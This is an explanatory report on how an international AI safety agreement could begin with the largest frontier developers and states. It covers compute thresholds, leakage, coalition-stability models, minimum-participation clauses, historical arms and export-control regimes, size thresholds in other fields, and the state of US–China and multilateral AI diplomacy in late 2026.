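# International AI Safety Agreements That Start with the Largest Developers

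## What it means to start with the largest developers

In an international AI safety agreement, states accept common rules for how companies build and release advanced AI systems. The rules might require companies to test a model before release, report accidents, or stop training beyond some level of capability. As of early December 2026, no binding agreement limits the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train those systems, and many proposals would start with these companies and cover others later. Supporters expect a short list of firms to be easier to agree on and monitor, and they think the most serious risks come from those firms' models.

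The worry about an agreement that starts with the largest developers is that it will leave gaps, and that AI development will move to wherever the agreement doesn't apply. How serious this is depends on the particular gap and on how an agreement between governments binds companies.

### States first, developers through them

Treaties bind states, so companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba could not normally become parties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state must carry out in good faith the treaties it has joined, and a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A company acquires duties when its government writes the treaty into national law, for example through a statute or a licence required to train a model.

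The United States and China are planning a channel for AI accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, who works on China and technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then could the two governments agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Without a domestic reporting requirement, the US official using the channel may know no more about an incident than the press has reported.

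Deciding whom an agreement covers first involves two choices. The first is which states join at the start, known as the founding group. (A state that has accepted the agreement is a party; one that has not is a non-party.) The second is which developers inside the party states have duties. An agreement might have 150 parties and put duties on five companies, or have three parties and cover every university laboratory in them. Proposals differ on whether the founding group must include both the United States and China from the first day, and they differ separately on which developers to cover.

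A rule can identify the largest developers by using a threshold, a measured level above which duties apply. The measure may be revenue, but for AI it is often training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates training compute for language models as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) processed in training. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat below the 10²⁵ that the European Union's AI Act uses. A developer can calculate this before training starts, so duties can begin before the model exists. But compute measures what goes into a model and is only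 a rough guide to what the model can do.

Suppose two states, Norland and Sarrow, join an agreement that imposes duties on any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A third state, Estmark, does not join.

- Halden AI, in Norland, trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It is a covered developer: it has duties under the agreement as Norland has carried it into law.
- Pipit Labs, also in Norland, trains with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It is an exempt developer: its state is a party, but Pipit is too small to have the duties.
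- Corvane, in Estmark, trains with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It is an outside developer. Its model is larger than Halden's, and this makes no difference, because Estmark has promised nothing.

Norland might still regulate what Corvane sells to Norlanders, but that is a power over a market and leaves Corvane's work at home alone.

The agreement may also include a phase-in, a plan to extend duties to more states or smaller developers after the first phase. If the threshold falls to 10²⁴ FLOP in the fifth year, Pipit becomes a covered developer even though Pipit itself hasn't changed. If Estmark joins the agreement in the fifth year, Corvane becomes one. A promise to "expand coverage over time" is vague unless it specifies whether coverage will extend to more states or to smaller developers.

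### Three problems that look like one

Critics of partial agreements often object that developers will go elsewhere, but they are grouping together three different events, one for each of the invented firms.

Halden may relocate, which means moving the company, its staff, its computing or its models to a place where the duties do not apply. It can move these separately. Halden could register in Estmark and keep its engineers at home. It could rent a data centre in Estmark and run everything else from Norland, or send a finished model abroad, since a model is a set of files. Whether any of these moves frees Halden from the duties depends on whether Norland's law applies based on where a company is registered, where it trains its models or where it sells them. Governments can also try to stop companies from moving. President Trump announced penalties on 20 November 2026 for American companies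 that try to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he carries out the plan, it would make it harder to move computing abroad, but not people or files.

Pipit may develop more capable models or relocate before the rules apply to it. It can train one model after another just under the threshold, and because training methods improve, a model of that size may in a few years match what Halden's does today. A phase-in with a published timetable also tempts Pipit to leave, since it knows when its duties will begin. With forty employees and rented computers, it can move to Estmark far more cheaply than Halden can.

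Corvane may expand even if nobody relocates. Suppose the agreement's tests delay Halden's releases by six months. Some customers buy from Corvane instead, investors notice, and Corvane can afford a larger training run than it had planned. If Halden buys fewer chips, Corvane may also get them sooner or at a lower price. A regulator in Norland who counted only departures would miss this growth.

Leakage is the term for the total effect. It means growth of the regulated activity outside the rules that the rules themselves cause, whether or not any firm moves. Analysts usually express it as a rate:

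leakage rate = (extra activity outside the rules because of them) ÷ (activity inside the rules that they prevented)

Suppose covered developers would have used 100 units of training compute in a year but use 60 under the agreement. All other developers, whether exempt or outside the agreement, would have used 50 units but now use 58. The agreement cut covered developers' use by 40 units and raised everyone else's by 8, so the leakage rate is 20 percent and total use is 32 units lower than it would have been. The hard part is estimating what developers would have used without the agreement. If the other developers used 40 units the year before, a careless comparison with that year would put their growth at 18 units and the leakage rate at 45 percent, even though 10 of those 18 units would have been added anyway.

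In AI development, the amount of compute does not directly measure danger, so eight units spent on one very capable model with no safeguards could matter more than the ratio suggests. On the other hand, many proposed duties require tests and reports and do not cap training. Duties that cost little to meet may prevent very little training inside the rules, and developers would then have little reason to leave and competitors would have little to gain.

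The remedies differ too. A law that still applies to Halden when it moves abroad would not cover Corvane. A lower threshold would cover Pipit but may give other small firms a reason to leave. Bringing Estmark into the agreement would cover Corvane and remove a place for Halden and Pipit to move to. This is why so much depends on the founding group and the diplomacy needed to form it.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

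The closest precedent for a developers-first arrangement is the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), published by the UK government. Sixteen companies accepted them in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. The list depended on which companies were willing to sign, so it included firms far from the frontier as well as the leading developers.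 The commitments were voluntary, each company set its own limits, and no state agreed to enforce them.

Talks between the American and Chinese governments began in Switzerland in the same month and went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic concern and turned quickly to American export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). In November 2024, the two governments agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Official contact on AI safety then lapsed until Trump visited China in May 2026, when the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue, according to the newsletter aisafetychina (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the change was prompted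 by shared alarm over Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

The United States and China formalized their dialogue in September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) presents both governments' announcements, which nearly match. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a further exchange by or in November, and a channel for communication about AI incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing calls it AI. Neither announcement requires anything of developers. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought these limited results might already be close to the most the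 relationship could support.

Expectations for November were a little higher. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but the account mentions no AI agreement or separate round of the dialogue. Bessent, however, said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,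 Bessent says*. No written statement after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and by 28 November neither government had explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Trump added on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This is a change of tone from September, when he was reluctant to add any. But KJZZ found no details of what the guardrails would require or when negotiations would start, and Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The military understanding concerns what armed forces do with AI, so it would change nothing for Halden, Pipit and Corvane even if both governments kept to it.

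A different set of states has asked for much more. On 22 September the Dutch government published a statement in which leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, call for control of frontier AI. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the statement's demands. Testing before release should be mandatory, and companies should let qualified outside experts assess their models. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Someone would have to test a model to establish whether it had crossed a capability threshold, whereas a threshold of training compute requires only a count of operations. The signatories include the leaders of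 Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore.

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, and their absence matters more than the number of signatures. If the 21 signatories founded an agreement by themselves and set a high threshold, they might have very few covered developers at home, while the American and Chinese companies whose models prompted the statement would be outside the agreement. Access to the signatories' markets would still give them considerable bargaining power, but they would not have a treaty that binds the states where frontier training happens.

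The White House has preferred to deal with companies directly. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written two weeks later by Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, discussed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and leading AI companies. It approved of the commitment in many ways as a voluntary path towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The accord comes close to listing the largest American developers, which the 21-country statement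 does not attempt. Yet the six do not include Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in Seoul, or any company from outside the United States.

The next occasion is the summit of the G20, the group of large economies, on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Trump and Xi may meet there for the fourth time in the year. The AI text already before the leaders points away from binding rules. In early September all 20 members backed the American "Carolina Principles", according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report. The principles urge governments to write rules sector by sector and avoid creating new regulators. Germany, Canada and Australia supported them and, less than three weeks later, signed the call for a possible international supervisor. The United Kingdom, which did not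 sign that call, is due to hold the G20 presidency next. Stanciuc reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the presidency to broker a global agreement on AI.

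## Which states have to join first

The 21 governments that called for control of frontier AI in September would make a very different founding group from the two that agreed on an incident channel that month. For more than thirty years, economists have studied the choice of founding members, mainly for environmental treaties. When some countries cut their pollution, every country benefits, so each has a reason to leave the cutting to others. Restraint in AI raises the same problem if it makes people safer everywhere, including in states that have promised nothing.

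### How many states will stay in

The standard model comes from the economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), which starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty. States can refuse to join, and members can leave, so an agreement lasts only if staying in serves its members. Barrett calls an agreement stable when no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. In the model, members do what is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. If a member leaves, the remaining members find it worthwhile to do less, and that loss is the only punishment the leaver suffers.

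Suppose ten identical states could each restrain their AI developers. Each state that does so lowers its own payoff by 5 and raises every state's payoff by 2, including its own. A state acting alone would lose 3 overall, so none would start. Two states restraining together would each gain 4 and lose 5, for a net loss of 1. Three would each gain 6 and lose 5, for a net gain of 1. None of the three will leave, because the other two would then each lose 1 by continuing, so they would stop and the leaver's gain of 1 would fall to zero.

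A fourth state does better outside the agreement. As a member, it would gain 8 and lose 5, for a net gain of 3. Outside, it gains 6 from the other three and loses nothing, so it stays out, or leaves if it has already joined. The stable agreement therefore has three members with a net gain of 1 each and seven outsiders with a gain of 6 each, for a total of 45. If all ten states restrained their developers, each would have a net gain of 15, for a total of 150.

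In Barrett's own version, states also choose how much to do. A paper published by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through it with pollution as the example. Each state's net benefit is

ωQ − cq²/2

where Q is the total cut in pollution by all states, q is the state's own cut, ω is what each unit of Q is worth to a state, and c sets how steeply costs rise. An outsider cuts until one more unit would cost it more than ω, which gives q = ω/c. Each of k members counts the benefit to all k, which gives q = kω/c. With ten states, ω = 10 and c = 0.25, an outsider cuts 40 units and each of three members cuts 120. Without an agreement every state earns 3,800. With three members, each member earns 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. A fourth member would earn only 5,600, so again the agreement stops at three. World earnings rise from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would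 bring 200,000, so the stable agreement captures about 12 percent of the possible gain.

The number three comes from these equations. Under other assumptions in the same paper, the stable group ranges from no states to all of them. When there are many states, though, a large group forms only if cooperation would achieve little more than the states would on their own. Barrett explains why in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999). The larger the gains from cooperation, the harsher the punishment needed to stop states from free riding. Harsh punishments usually hurt the states that impose them, so the threat isn't credible.

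When states are identical, it is also unclear which ones will join, since each would prefer to be one of the outsiders. The FAO paper points out that this is less of a problem when some states gain more from joining than others. States are very unequal in AI, so the three states from the earlier example now have different shares of the world's frontier training. Norland has 0.50, Sarrow 0.35 and Estmark 0.10, and the remaining 0.05 belongs to states that never join. Each state loses 3 times its own share by restraining its developers, and every state gains 2 times the total share restrained.

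| | Norland | Sarrow | Estmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activity | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Cost of restraint | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| Net gain if it restrains alone | −0.50 | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Net gain if Norland and Sarrow restrain | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.70 |
| Net gain if all three restrain | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1.60 |

Norland and Sarrow form a stable pair. Together they restrain 0.85 of the activity, which gives every state a benefit of 1.70, more than either member's costs. If one left, the other would stop too, because it would lose by restraining alone, and the state that left would get no benefit. Estmark could raise every state's benefit to 1.90 by joining, but its own cost of 0.30 would leave it with 1.60, less than the 1.70 it gets by staying out.

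No agreement works without both large states, Norland and Sarrow. Norland breaks even only if its partners together restrain at least 0.25, and Estmark and all the smaller states have a combined 0.15. Even if they all signed, Norland would therefore lose by joining them without Sarrow. This is the best theoretical argument for starting with the largest states, and it is also an argument against starting with only one.

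Estmark's refusal does little harm here. If it joined, Norland and Sarrow would each gain 0.20 and Estmark would lose 0.10, so the other two could pay Estmark to join and still come out ahead. But each would prefer that the other pay. Barrett describes this happening under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, where compensation for developing countries shifted the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere.

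The results in the table depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that costs rise in proportion to a state's share, so Norland gains the least from an agreement that can't exist without it. The second is that all three governments value restraint equally. A government that sees AI mainly as a race it can win might place almost no value on restraint, and then no arrangement of shares would persuade it to join.

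### Small and strict, or broad from the start

A second argument for a small founding group is that it can produce stricter rules. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) models an organization whose members vote on one policy that then applies to all of them. For example, if eleven states join and a simple majority decides, the limit will be the one preferred by the sixth-strictest state. If only the five strictest join, it will be the one preferred by the third-strictest, and the group can admit other states as they become willing to accept that limit. The paper concludes that organizations that start small tend to achieve deeper cooperation than those that start large, meaning that their members change their behaviour more.

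Research on trade agreements gives this some support. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that a large group negotiating a first agreement has more varied preferences, which discourages deep commitments. They would not expect the same problem in follow-up agreements. If they are right, keeping the group small matters most in the first negotiation. The coalition may still expand later. In the model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a coalition can start with few members and grow large.

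Gilligan (2004) argues in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that this argument wrongly assumes every member must have the same limit. In the eleven-state example, a reluctant state weakens the agreement only because of that assumption. If states bargain over separate limits, a reluctant state can accept a modest duty while the others keep their strict ones. The others would then gain nothing by excluding it, and would lose whatever it was prepared to do. Gilligan points out that the Montreal Protocol and the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, allowed members different levels of emissions. He also notes that the founders of the postwar trade and monetary systems invited a wide range of states to join. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 percent of the market economies of the time, and some of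 its early members were among the most protectionist states in the world.

Barrett also sees a case for a broad but shallow treaty where the total cost of restraint falls as more states take part, as he expects with climate change. But he warns that full membership can hide free riding, since every state may sign because the treaty requires so little of each.

Which side is right about AI depends on the duty a treaty imposes. If a treaty bans training runs above one level of compute everywhere, all members share a single limit and each reluctant founder will want to raise it, which is the danger in the eleven-state example. Duties to report accidents or to secure models against theft can vary from state to state, so Gilligan's reasoning applies to them. One treaty could contain both kinds of duty. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue more generally, in *Is there a "Depth versus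 Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, that treaty depth has several dimensions, so a simple trade-off between depth and membership is probably misleading.

The two camps also measure breadth differently. The Montreal Protocol took effect with 29 states and the European Community, a small group by number of countries, but according to Gilligan those members accounted for 82 percent of the world's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-depleting chemicals. A founding group of two or three states could be broad in the same sense for AI if they accounted for a similarly large share of its development.

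### Clauses that make states wait for each other

Norland may be willing to restrain its developers alongside Sarrow and still refuse to ratify first, since it would lose 0.50 if Sarrow then changed its mind. A minimum-participation clause removes this risk by delaying the treaty's entry into force until enough states, or states with enough of the regulated activity, have joined. If the clause requires ratification by states that account for 80 percent of frontier training, Norland can ratify safely, because its duties start only when Sarrow ratifies too.

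A higher minimum can also bring in a state that would otherwise stay out. If the clause requires 90 percent, Norland and Sarrow's combined 85 percent is no longer enough, and the treaty can't take effect without Estmark. Estmark then gets 1.60 if it joins and nothing if it refuses, so it joins. With ten identical states, a clause that required all ten would give each of them 15 for joining and zero for refusing.

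The minimum works only if the other states would really go without a treaty when it is not met. Estmark knows that if it still refuses, Norland and Sarrow would be better off with a treaty for two than with none, and could lower the minimum. A clause on entry into force also does not prevent later departures. Suppose all ten identical states have joined and one then leaves. It collects 18 from the other nine, who still gain 13 each and would rather continue. But each of the nine has the same reason to leave, and departures stop only when three members are left. A clause ending the treaty after the first departure would have the same weakness as the minimum, because the nine would want to renegotiate it as soon as it applied. Barrett makes this objection to theories in which states sustain cooperation by threatening to abandon it, and he notes that the parties to the Montreal Protocol renegotiated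 their treaty several times in ten years.

Requiring certain states to join first can protect the others from being bound without them, but it can also let a holdout delay or block the treaty. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications, from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of 1986 world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 parties, including industrialized states responsible for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected Kyoto in 2001, the others could not reach 55 percent without Russia, which gave Russia considerable bargaining power until it ratified in late 2004. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, and India,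 have not ratified.

For an AI treaty, the choice of measure would matter more than the exact percentage. If the treaty needed 20 ratifications, the signatories of the Dutch statement could bring it into force without the United States or China. Requiring ratification by states that together have 80 percent of frontier training compute would prevent this, but negotiators would first have to agree on how to measure each state's share.

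### When the least careful actor sets the risk

All the examples so far assume that each unit of restraint makes the world safer by the same amount, wherever it happens. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that economists had been too quick to assume this about goods that everyone shares. If xᵢ is what state i contributes and X is the protection everyone gets, there are at least three possible rules:

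- **Total:** X = the sum of all xᵢ. Climate change works roughly like this, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from.
- **Weakest link:** X = the smallest xᵢ. A sea wall protects an island only as well as its lowest stretch.
- **Best shot:** X = the largest xᵢ. If one country finds a vaccine and shares it, the failed attempts elsewhere don't matter.

Barrett (2007) builds much of *Why Cooperate?* on these differences and treats agreements about what states should refrain from doing separately. A review of the book notes that the world can limit climate change without Monaco and Montenegro because they emit so little, but that solving a weakest-link problem requires every country to take part.

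Some dangers from AI depend on the total amount of development. For example, the pressure on companies to release models quickly probably grows with the number and size of their competitors, so restraint by the largest ones would relieve much of it. Other dangers depend on the least careful developer. If one uncontrolled model could do catastrophic harm wherever it was trained, restraining 85 percent of training would not reduce the danger by the same proportion.

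Suppose instead that Norland, Sarrow and Estmark face a weakest-link rule, under which each state gains 2 if all three restrain their developers and nothing otherwise. An agreement between only the two largest would fail, because Norland would lose 1.50 and Sarrow 1.05 for no benefit. An agreement among all three gives Norland a net gain of 0.50, Sarrow 0.95 and Estmark 1.70. Estmark no longer has a reason to free ride, because it would lose the benefit by leaving. That makes cooperation easier in one way, but the agreement now depends on every state that could cause the harm. If Estmark doesn't believe in the danger, or can't control what happens on its territory, the other two gain nothing from their restraint.

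The case for starting with the largest developers still holds in a weaker form, because an actor has to be capable as well as careless to cause this kind of harm. A state with no developer near the frontier is not yet a weak link. The time the first group has before others catch up is therefore crucial. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An American–Chinese agreement without global enforcement would probably hold for a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Its estimates are rough,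 but they suggest that a founding pair would gain little more than time to bring in others.

### Who founded three earlier regimes, and who stayed out

Governments have started agreements on dangerous technology with small groups before. The three regimes below had different founding members, and outsiders caused trouble in each, though to very different degrees.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 most closely resembles the example of Norland and Sarrow. Its founders were the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy, which had the world's largest remaining navies after the First World War. To end an expensive race to build battleships, they accepted unequal limits on the total displacement of these ships: 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Outsiders had little effect at first because few other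 states could build a modern battleship. The main exception was Germany, which was not a party to the treaty but was already restricted by the peace settlement of 1919. In 1929 it began building the *Deutschland*, a ship that had heavier guns than the treaty allowed on cruisers and was faster than most battleships. France responded by building a fast battleship.

The treaty ended because Japan, one of its founders, left. Japan had come to resent its lower limit and gave notice in December 1934, which left it free to build what it liked when the treaty expired at the end of 1936. The founders had also moved much of their competition into cruisers, since the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) includes the treaty in a survey of agreements on arms and the environment. None of them sets conditions for ending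 the whole agreement, and they deal mainly with a state that wants to leave before the goal has been met.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The following year, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. These seven suppliers included countries from both sides of the Cold War, as well as France, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

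Pakistan nevertheless built nuclear bombs outside the group and tested several in 1998. The engineer A. Q. Khan had brought centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands, and his organization bought many of the parts from European companies, including some in the founding countries. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. China, which was also outside the group until 2004, helped Pakistan build power reactors.

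A narrower group founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan. They wanted to stop the spread of missiles able to carry a nuclear weapon, which they defined at first as those that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The founders did not include the Soviet Union or China, two of the largest missile makers. China sold medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia in a deal that became public in 1988. North Korea copied Soviet missiles and sold its versions and their successors to Iran, Syria and Pakistan. The regime had some success with states that wanted good relations with its founders. Argentina, for example, gave up its Condor missile under American pressure and joined in 1993.

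This record doesn't show what would have happened without the regimes. Far fewer states have nuclear weapons than many governments feared in the 1960s, and export controls may be part of the reason, along with alliances and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The distinction between risks that depend on total activity and risks that depend on the least careful actor helps explain why the naval treaty and the supplier groups failed in different ways. A few extra battleships in a minor navy hardly changed the balance at sea, so the founders lost little by leaving out small states. A buyer looking for centrifuge parts or missiles needs only one willing supplier, and that supplier can charge more when the founders refuse to sell. AI may start out like battleships, which took years and enormous shipyards to build, and become more like centrifuge designs once someone has trained a model and others can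 copy the files.

### Founders proposed for AI

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China join first, as the initial members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council could later admit other states with significant power or influence over AI development, but it would stay small so that the agreement can change quickly. Membership of the agreement itself would be as wide as possible. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries' influence to bring in nearly all other states, helped by benefits such as access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by economic sanctions where necessary. They concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

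The proposal's choice of founders makes sense, since neither country could rely on the other's restraint without an agreement and no group of smaller states could replace either. It is less certain that other states will follow. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group from its first meeting, but Pakistan still developed nuclear weapons. AI chips, which the proposal relies heavily on tracking, may be easier to control than centrifuge parts because so few companies can make them.

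Finke assumes a larger group, the members of NATO together with China, in a paper about how an agreement should end. He doesn't argue that these states ought to be the founders. He thinks every state able to host frontier development would probably sign eventually, but he deliberately assumes a worse case in which weaker states with some capability stay outside. He also assumes that the signatories cannot reliably foresee or prevent an outsider's expansion.

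Because of that assumption, he recommends a short notice period for withdrawal. He imagines an outsider that was well behind but now has the chips for a training run at the agreed limit and has begun to build the data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he suggests four months' notice, which would let a signatory leave and resume development before the outsider catches up. But a single fast-growing outsider could then break up the founding group, much as Estmark's expansion might persuade Norland to leave.

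NATO is a convenient starting group because its members already work together, but it only partly matches where AI is developed. It would bring in Britain, France and the Netherlands, home of the company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines. It would leave out Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and companies from South Korea and the Emirates signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

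*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a wider range of designs. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants the United States and China to join first, followed by the European Union, and the review suggests that a treaty between two states may be more feasible in the short term than one among many. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a United Nations treaty that prohibits dangerous AI. Robert Trager and his co-authors propose an International AI Organisation to certify that states meet international standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, so states would have more reason to join if the group's market were larger, and in principle the group could start without the two largest developers of AI.

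José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas prefer a framework convention, which begins with general obligations for many states and adds detailed ones later in separate agreements called protocols. The best-known example is the United Nations climate convention. They recognize that such a convention could be too broad to achieve much. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Villalobos and Maas would address this by listing the planned protocols at the start, with timetables for negotiating them. Their approach is close to the case for broad membership from the start, since each protocol could bind different states to different degrees.

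The protocol limiting frontier training would still need the United States and China. Any state could ratify the convention, and ratification would be easiest for states with no frontier developers because they would have almost nothing to restrain. The protocol could take effect with dozens of parties and hardly any covered developers unless its entry into force depended on the share of training compute its members control.

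## Size thresholds in shipping, aviation, tax, chemicals and nuclear safeguards

If the United States and China joined a protocol on frontier training, they would still have to decide which of their own companies it covers. Governments have made this kind of decision many times in other fields. International rules for ships, airlines, multinational companies, chemical plants and national stocks of nuclear material all exempt the small ones from some or all requirements.

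| Regime | Unit measured | Level | Reason for the level | Actors exempted | Activity still covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships: fuel reporting | Gross tonnage | 5,000 | Less paperwork for little loss of coverage | 41% of ships of 400 or more calling at EU ports; no world figure | About 85% of CO₂ from international shipping |
| Airlines: CORSIA | CO₂ from international flights | 10,000 tonnes a year | Spares small operators the administration | Not stated in the rules | Not stated in the rules |
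| States: CORSIA from 2027 | Share of world air traffic in 2018 | 0.5%, or a place among the states that make up the top 90% | Spares states with little aviation | Most small states, plus poor, landlocked and island states | 90% of traffic, before the exemptions for poor, landlocked and island states |
| Companies: global minimum tax | Worldwide revenue of the group | €750 million in two of the last four years | Matches an earlier reporting rule | 85–90% of multinational groups | About 90% of corporate revenue |
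| Chemical plants: Chemical Weapons Convention | Weight of a listed chemical per year | Declaration above 1 kg to 30 tonnes; inspection above 10 kg to 200 tonnes | Lower for more dangerous chemicals | Not stated in the rules | Not stated in the rules |
| Nuclear material: Small Quantities Protocol | Weight, adjusted for enrichment | 1 kg of plutonium or its equivalent; 10 tonnes of natural uranium | Little to inspect | Roughly 100 states have had reduced duties | Not stated in the rules |

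### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sizes ships by gross tonnage (GT), which despite its name measures volume. A convention of 1969 gives the formula

GT = V × (0.2 + 0.02 × log₁₀V)

where V is the volume of the ship's enclosed spaces in cubic metres. A ship of 5,000 GT encloses about 17,500 cubic metres, or seven Olympic swimming pools. One of 400 GT encloses about 1,500.

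IMO has used both thresholds in its climate rules. Energy-efficiency standards have applied to ships of 400 GT and above since 2013, and ships of 5,000 GT and above have had to report their fuel consumption since 2019, according to *Greenhouse gas emissions from international shipping*, a guide from the Australian maritime regulator, AMSA. IMO estimates that ships above 5,000 GT produce about 85 percent of international shipping's carbon dioxide.

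The 5,000 gross tonnage (GT) threshold came from the European Union, which chose it in 2015 for its own reporting rules. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2015/757 on the monitoring, reporting and verification* (2025) reassessed it. In 2023, 12,344 ships above the threshold reported voyages to or from EU ports and emitted 126.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Another 8,525 ships between 400 and 4,999 GT emitted about 19 million tonnes. The threshold therefore excluded 41 percent of the ships in the two groups and 13 percent of their combined emissions.

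Reporting costs a shipping company an estimated €3,690 a year for a small ship and €3,390 for a large one. Small ships emit much less, so each tonne of their emissions costs on average seven times as much to monitor. Most companies that run small ships would also be new to the system. This is a good argument for a size threshold, though it doesn't show that 5,000 GT is the right one.

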